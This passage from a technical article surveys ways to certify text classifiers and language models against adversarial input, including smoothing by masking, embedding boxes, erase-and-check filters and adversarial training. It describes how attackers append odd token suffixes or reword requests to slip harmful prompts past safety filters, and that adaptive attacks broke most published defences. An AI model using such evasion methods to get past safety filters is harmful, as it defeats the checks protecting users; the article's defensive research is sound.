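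With three tokens of values −10, 0 and 10, and $a = 1$, the output for the middle token is 0 and the slope is 67. Raising the middle token to 0.1 moves its output to about 5.8. If the outer tokens are −100 and 100 instead, the slope is 6,667.

Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance and makes two of the weight matrices equal. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for any fixed text length $N$, but their bound on it grows roughly as $\sqrt N \log N$.

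In practice, the inputs to attention are bounded, because normalisation layers rescale every token first. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that on bounded inputs, attention's Lipschitz constant grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens. The researchers measured growth closer to the fourth root on text extracts in the language models BERT and GPT-2, but they also constructed inputs that reached the square root. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies the worst-case sensitivity by ten and the sensitivity on ordinary text by about three. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) also argues that the lack of a global constant is not a significant limitation, since the input space is finite.

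That argument guarantees a finite bound, but not a useful one. Layer normalisation adds another difficulty. It divides by the spread of a token's values, so its sensitivity grows without limit as that spread approaches zero, as Brau and colleagues note. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how much accuracy a model can lose when its bound is kept small. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary baseline raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With a bound that large, any realistic margin gives a radius of practically zero, although the model's true sensitivity may be far lower.

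Smoothing can certify transformers, the type of network built around attention, at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The classifier in Carlini and colleagues' denoising system is a transformer, and the system certified far more ImageNet images than LipNeXt at the same radius. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii, which is true for Lipschitz certificates.

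### What counts as a small change to a text?

Even a good bound on attention would leave the problem of defining the perturbation. An attacker replaces, inserts or deletes tokens, since a word can't be changed by adding 0.01 to it. The number of possibilities grows very quickly with the number of tokens changed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to append 20 tokens to a prompt.

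The number of edits to a text is a poor measure of how much its meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "do not take this with alcohol" is a single edit that reverses the advice, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. For images, ε is an imperfect but fixed numerical stand-in for "looks the same", whereas "means the same" has no agreed mathematical definition that a verifier could use.

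The required output is also harder to specify. A certificate for the next token does not cover the rest of the answer, and "the answer is harmless" is not an inequality between scores. Most published proofs therefore concern text classifiers and define the allowed changes in a form that a program can handle.

### Boxes around sentence embeddings

The safeNLP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, moves the problem from words to numbers. Its designers wanted to check two classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question that EU law requires it to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical queries for which bad advice could do harm. The designers built each problem as follows:

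1. Take a sentence from the positive class, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by asking a language model for paraphrases.
3. Convert all the variants into points in a 30-dimensional space with Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains these points.

The verifier must then prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the positive class. Each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and a second layer with two outputs, about 4,000 parameters in all. The 2025 competition used 1,080 boxes with a limit of 20 seconds each, or six hours at most for the whole set.

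A successful proof covers infinitely many points in the box, but only finitely many of them are known paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Nobody verifies the much larger network that computes the embedding. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the property requires a wrong answer. A smaller box makes this less likely but covers fewer paraphrases.

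### Voting over texts with missing words

Randomized smoothing can avoid embeddings by masking words instead of adding Gaussian noise. RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2021) classifies many copies of a text, each with most of its words masked at random, and returns the majority answer.

Suppose a text has $h$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and an attacker replaces $d$. If a copy hides all $d$ replaced words, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the original, so the classifier gives the same answer. The share of votes for the original class can therefore fall by at most the probability that at least one replaced word stays visible:

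$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

The label is safe if the original share exceeds $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. For a text of 40 words with 4 visible, certifying the label against two replacements requires a share above 69%, and certifying it against five requires a share above 93%. Six replacements require 99.25%, so at the usual confidence of 99.9%, all of 1,000 copies would have to agree. Seven replacements are impossible to certify by this argument.

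Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the articles in a news collection against any replacement of five words, and more than half of the sentences from film reviews against any replacement of two. Each certificate takes one run of the classifier per copy. The guarantee includes replacements that change the meaning, which is a drawback for reviews. If someone replaces "good" with "dreadful", the right label changes, but a classifier with a valid certificate for one word must give both sentences the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

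Masking also assumes that the number of words stays the same. *RS-Del* (Huang et al., 2023) deletes parts of the input instead, and its proof covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. For a detector that reads the raw bytes of a program, it certified 91% of files against up to 128 edited bytes.

A third method gives a deterministic certificate for text in one forward pass. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), whose work Brau and colleagues describe, bound the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional classifier with respect to edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. On news articles, they certified 38.8% of texts against one edit and 13.9% against two. The method certifies against far fewer edits than masking does, but it is about 10,000 times faster than earlier verifiers.

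### Certified filters for harmful prompts

Some attackers append a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises the request as harmful. Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee against this attack in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their erase-and-check method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

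If an attacker appends at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions the procedure checks is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the procedure rejects the altered prompt too. This proof holds for any deterministic filter, including a large language model, because it doesn't depend on how the filter works internally. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 appended tokens, the procedure provably rejected 92% of the harmful prompts in the test and accepted 94% of the safe ones.

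For a suffix of 20 tokens, the procedure runs the filter 21 times. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows quickly, reaching 166,751 for a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions. Each additional check also adds a chance that the filter flags a safe prompt by mistake.

The certificate does not cover a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise in its plain form, or one that the attacker rewords. The 92% is a share of the test prompts, so how well it applies to real requests depends on how well the prompts represent them.

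### Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training needs only examples of prompts that should and should not get an answer, not a definition of meaning. The inner search uses the most computation, because finding a damaging sequence of tokens can take thousands of model runs. Many recent methods therefore perturb the tokens' embeddings or the model's internal values, where they can follow the gradient directly, as in an image. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported that such training outperformed an earlier method based on token search while using orders of magnitude less computation.

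A continuous perturbation may not correspond to any real text, and a model trained only on such perturbations can remain vulnerable to rewording. MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) therefore combines paraphrased prompts with continuous perturbations. Dékány and colleagues counted a harmful request as successful if at least one of several attacks obtained an answer; AutoAttack applies a similar rule to images. By this measure, fewer than 20% of requests succeeded against MixAT, compared with more than 50% against earlier defences.

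That is a substantial improvement, but many requests still get through, and the figure is only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe and colleagues trained and attacked models of many sizes on classification tasks. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to become robust. At every size tested, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did, although the trends suggested this might eventually reverse for larger models.

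In 2025, adaptive attacks broke most of the published language-model defences they were tested against, so robustness figures from a defence's own designers need as much caution for language models as for image models.

### Proofs for small parts, or statistics for the whole?

One response is to reserve proofs for small components around a large model. For example, safeNLP suggests using verified classifiers to screen inputs before they reach a larger system. A network with 4,000 parameters is small enough for a complete verifier, and engineers can repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network.

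A proof about one component does not cover the rest of the system. The safeNLP proof starts from an embedding computed by an unverified network, and it does not cover the answer to a prompt that passes the filter. The approach is more convincing when the component reads numbers with a clear meaning. Suppose a language model can request payments, and a separate check rejects any above a fixed limit. A proof about that check holds whatever text led the model to make the request, provided that every payment has to go through the check.

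The alternative is to seek statistical guarantees for the large model itself. The verifier NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of inputs to estimate a range that will contain most future outputs. Kaulen and colleagues note that this method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. For a language model, one can draw prompts at random from a stated distribution and count failures. If 3,000 such prompts produce no harmful answer, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model.

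This bound concerns average behaviour, and random prompts, like random noise on images, are unlikely to include the rare inputs that an attacker would search for. Smoothing covers the worst case within a stated number of edits, but voting is awkward for free text. A thousand copies may produce a thousand differently worded answers, so another classifier has to decide which of them agree. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the model also has to generate half a million tokens.

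Statistical guarantees are the better choice for questions about rates, such as how often a model gives ordinary customers a wrong answer, but they are a poor basis for claiming that nobody can make the model do something. Where such a claim matters, it is more realistic for engineers to prove limits on what the surrounding system lets the model do than to prove a property of the model's answers.
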